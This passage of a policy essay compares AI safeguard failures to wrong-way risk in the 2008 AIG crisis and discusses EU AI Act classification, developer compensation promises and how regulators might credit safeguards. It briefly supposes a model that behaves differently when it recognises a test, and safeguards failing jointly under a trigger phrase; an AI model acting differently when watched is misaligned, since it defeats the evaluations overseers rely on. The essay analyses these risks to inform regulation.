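The developer has to notice the fault before repairing it, though. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests went unnoticed from April to July. If a fault lets through ten harmful answers a day and the developer takes 90 days to notice it, about 900 will go out before repair begins. Repair doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe, or if someone has already copied the model and removed its safeguards.

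The Federal Reserve could rescue AIG's customers because they needed money, but no central bank can supply a missing safeguard or undo an injury. A regulator can limit further harm by requiring corrections. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. Such an order is closer to closing a failed insurer than to paying its customers.

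A bank that overestimated AIG's protection was risking its own money, but a developer that overestimates its safeguards puts many other people at risk, so it has less reason to look for its own mistakes. This strengthens the case for outside checks, even if safeguard failure turns out to be only weakly linked to danger.

### A developer's promise to pay

The comparison with 2008 is literal in one situation. A developer that promises to compensate the victims of a catastrophe caused by its model is selling protection. That promise carries specific wrong-way risk, as does a put option that a company sells on its own shares.

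Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion, mostly because investors expect large future profits, and has $20 billion in cash. Its model then causes $300 billion of damage. Before the catastrophe, the company's value seemed to cover such a claim easily. Afterward its customers leave, regulators shut down the model and the rest of the business sells for $10 billion. If the developer has no other creditors, the victims share $30 billion, or 10 cents for each dollar of damage.

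With a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe each year, the expected uncovered damage is $2.7 billion a year. Someone who knows that the developer has a 1 percent chance of going bankrupt, but assumes that this is unrelated to the catastrophe, would estimate only $30 million a year. They would get this low figure even if they expected a bankrupt developer to pay nothing.

The promise still has some value. The developer could pay in full for $1 billion of damage, and its shareholders would have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost them almost $500 billion. But a catastrophe ten times as large would cost them hardly any more, so the deterrent barely strengthens as the harm grows beyond that point.

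Some of the remedies from finance would help. The developer could pay money in advance into a separate trust that its other creditors could not reach. A $60 billion trust would cover a fifth of the damage in the example, though few companies would willingly set aside that much. Insurance would also help if the insurer's own wealth did not depend on AI companies. An insurer that covered several developers with the same weakness would be in much the same position as a bond insurer that had guaranteed thirty similar CDOs.

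Fines are no substitute for any of this, because they do not compensate victims. Help Net Security reports that the maximum fine under the AI Act's enforcement rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

A promise to pay should not reduce a model's assessed chance of causing harm, because it affects only who bears the cost. In a catastrophe, it may have little effect even on who bears the cost.

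### How the EU treats safeguards when a provider objects

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and a provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Systemic risk means danger specific to the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health or security that could spread widely.

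According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Classification does not ban the model, but the provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text, allows the provider to argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". If the provider cannot show this, the model stays in the class.

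The article does not mention safeguards. A provider might claim that safety training is one of the model's characteristics because it changes the model itself, but this would be harder to claim for a separate filter. The Commission seems to reject both arguments in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), since it does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for leaving a model out of the class. In its view, a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

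The provider can still argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using test results and details of how it selected the training data. It could therefore cite its removal of material about dangerous subjects as evidence of what the model cannot do, but that would probably not be enough. The comparison covers general capabilities, and a model can perform poorly on questions about biological weapons and still be among the most advanced.

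The provider has the burden of proof and must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, those duties end. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even one below the threshold. The criteria it lists include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. It does not mention safeguards, although a provider that cut off a model's access to tools could presumably cite the change. After six months the provider can request a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

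Once a model is in the class, its provider can use safeguards to meet its duty to reduce risk. That duty is continuous, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the law. The EU therefore considers the model's capabilities before its safeguards. By contrast, UBS's reports showed managers only the net position.

The guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission will follow them when it enforces the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A provider could therefore still argue in court that its safeguards are characteristics of the model.

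### Three ways to give credit

When classifying a model, regulators could ignore its safeguards, give them partial credit, or credit only those that developers have tested under the dangerous condition.

Whatever the level of wrong-way risk, giving safeguards no credit has the advantage of keeping the provider legally required to test the model and keep reducing its risks. If safeguards could take a model out of the systemic-risk class, those duties would end, and the safeguards might then deteriorate without anyone outside the company finding out. Similarly, a bank that received capital relief for protection from AIG could stop paying attention to whether AIG would survive.

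The disadvantage is that a provider with excellent safeguards gets the same classification and bears the same extra costs as one with poor safeguards, so it gains nothing at this stage from its better work. This objection is fairly weak for the EU's rule, because good safeguards make the later duties easier to meet. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that developers also have commercial reasons to make their models behave as intended.

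The objection is much stronger if the decision is whether to allow a model's release. A regulator that ignored safeguards in that decision would have to forbid every model that would be dangerous without them, including models that are safe in practice.

Partial credit would avoid such extreme results. It would reward developers for adding safeguards and leave a margin for error, and regulators could apply it without knowing which conditions make safeguards fail. But regulators would have almost no evidence for choosing the discount. In the three-safeguard example, the developer claims to remove 99.9 percent of the risk. Half credit leaves about 50 percent of the risk, which happens to match the last row of the table. Half credit would be far too generous if the phrase appeared in 90 percent of dangerous cases, and too strict if the phrase appeared in 10 percent.

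The way regulators apply the discount matters as much as its size. Copying the Basel multiplier would raise the estimated chance of joint failure by a factor of 1.4, from 0.1 to 0.14 percent. If regulators instead gave half credit to each safeguard separately, one that stops 90 percent of harmful requests would count as stopping 45 percent. Three such safeguards would leave 17 percent of the estimated risk, and ten would leave 0.25 percent. A developer could then offset the discount by adding near copies of the same filter, unless regulators limited the total credit.

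Too much credit can also make people worse off by encouraging a release. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion and bring its users another $10 billion in benefits, but would cause $60 billion of expected harm, a fifth of which would fall on the developer. The developer would not release the model, because its $12 billion share of the harm exceeds its earnings. If safeguards halved the expected harm, the developer's share would fall to $6 billion and it would release the model, even though the total expected harm of $30 billion would still exceed the $20 billion in benefits. Guest and colleagues also warn that safety work can create a false sense of security and lead people to neglect other precautions. They still strongly support alignment work and think that regulators and others can manage both problems.

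Basing a safeguard's credit on tests addresses wrong-way risk most directly. In the example, all three original safeguards would fail every test that included the phrase, so they would earn no credit for those cases. The less reliable fourth safeguard would earn credit for stopping 60 percent of them. Developers would then have a reason to build protection that works when it is needed.

But a developer can run such a test only if it knows the dangerous condition and can reproduce it. A developer that doesn't know the phrase cannot include it. If the condition is that the model believes its actions are real, anything the model recognizes as a test won't create it. The results also go out of date when a new model arrives or attackers learn a new method.

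A developer that earns credit from tests has a reason to choose easy ones, so it also matters who runs them. The AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, and in 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for doing so with independent experts. The AI Office is also asking experts about embedded evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. Martino Lena reports a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside AI companies, and argues for a public taxonomy of developers' safety decisions so that regulators can see what each company chose.

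How much credit a safeguard should earn depends on what the regulator is deciding. When classifying a model, giving no credit seems best, because a mistake only means that the provider of a safe model has to do extra testing and reporting. When deciding whether to allow a release, regulators should count the safeguards that independent testers have tried under dangerous conditions, and limit the total credit in case there are dangerous conditions nobody has thought of. If they know of a dangerous condition but cannot reproduce it, they should assume that any safeguard the condition might disable will fail.
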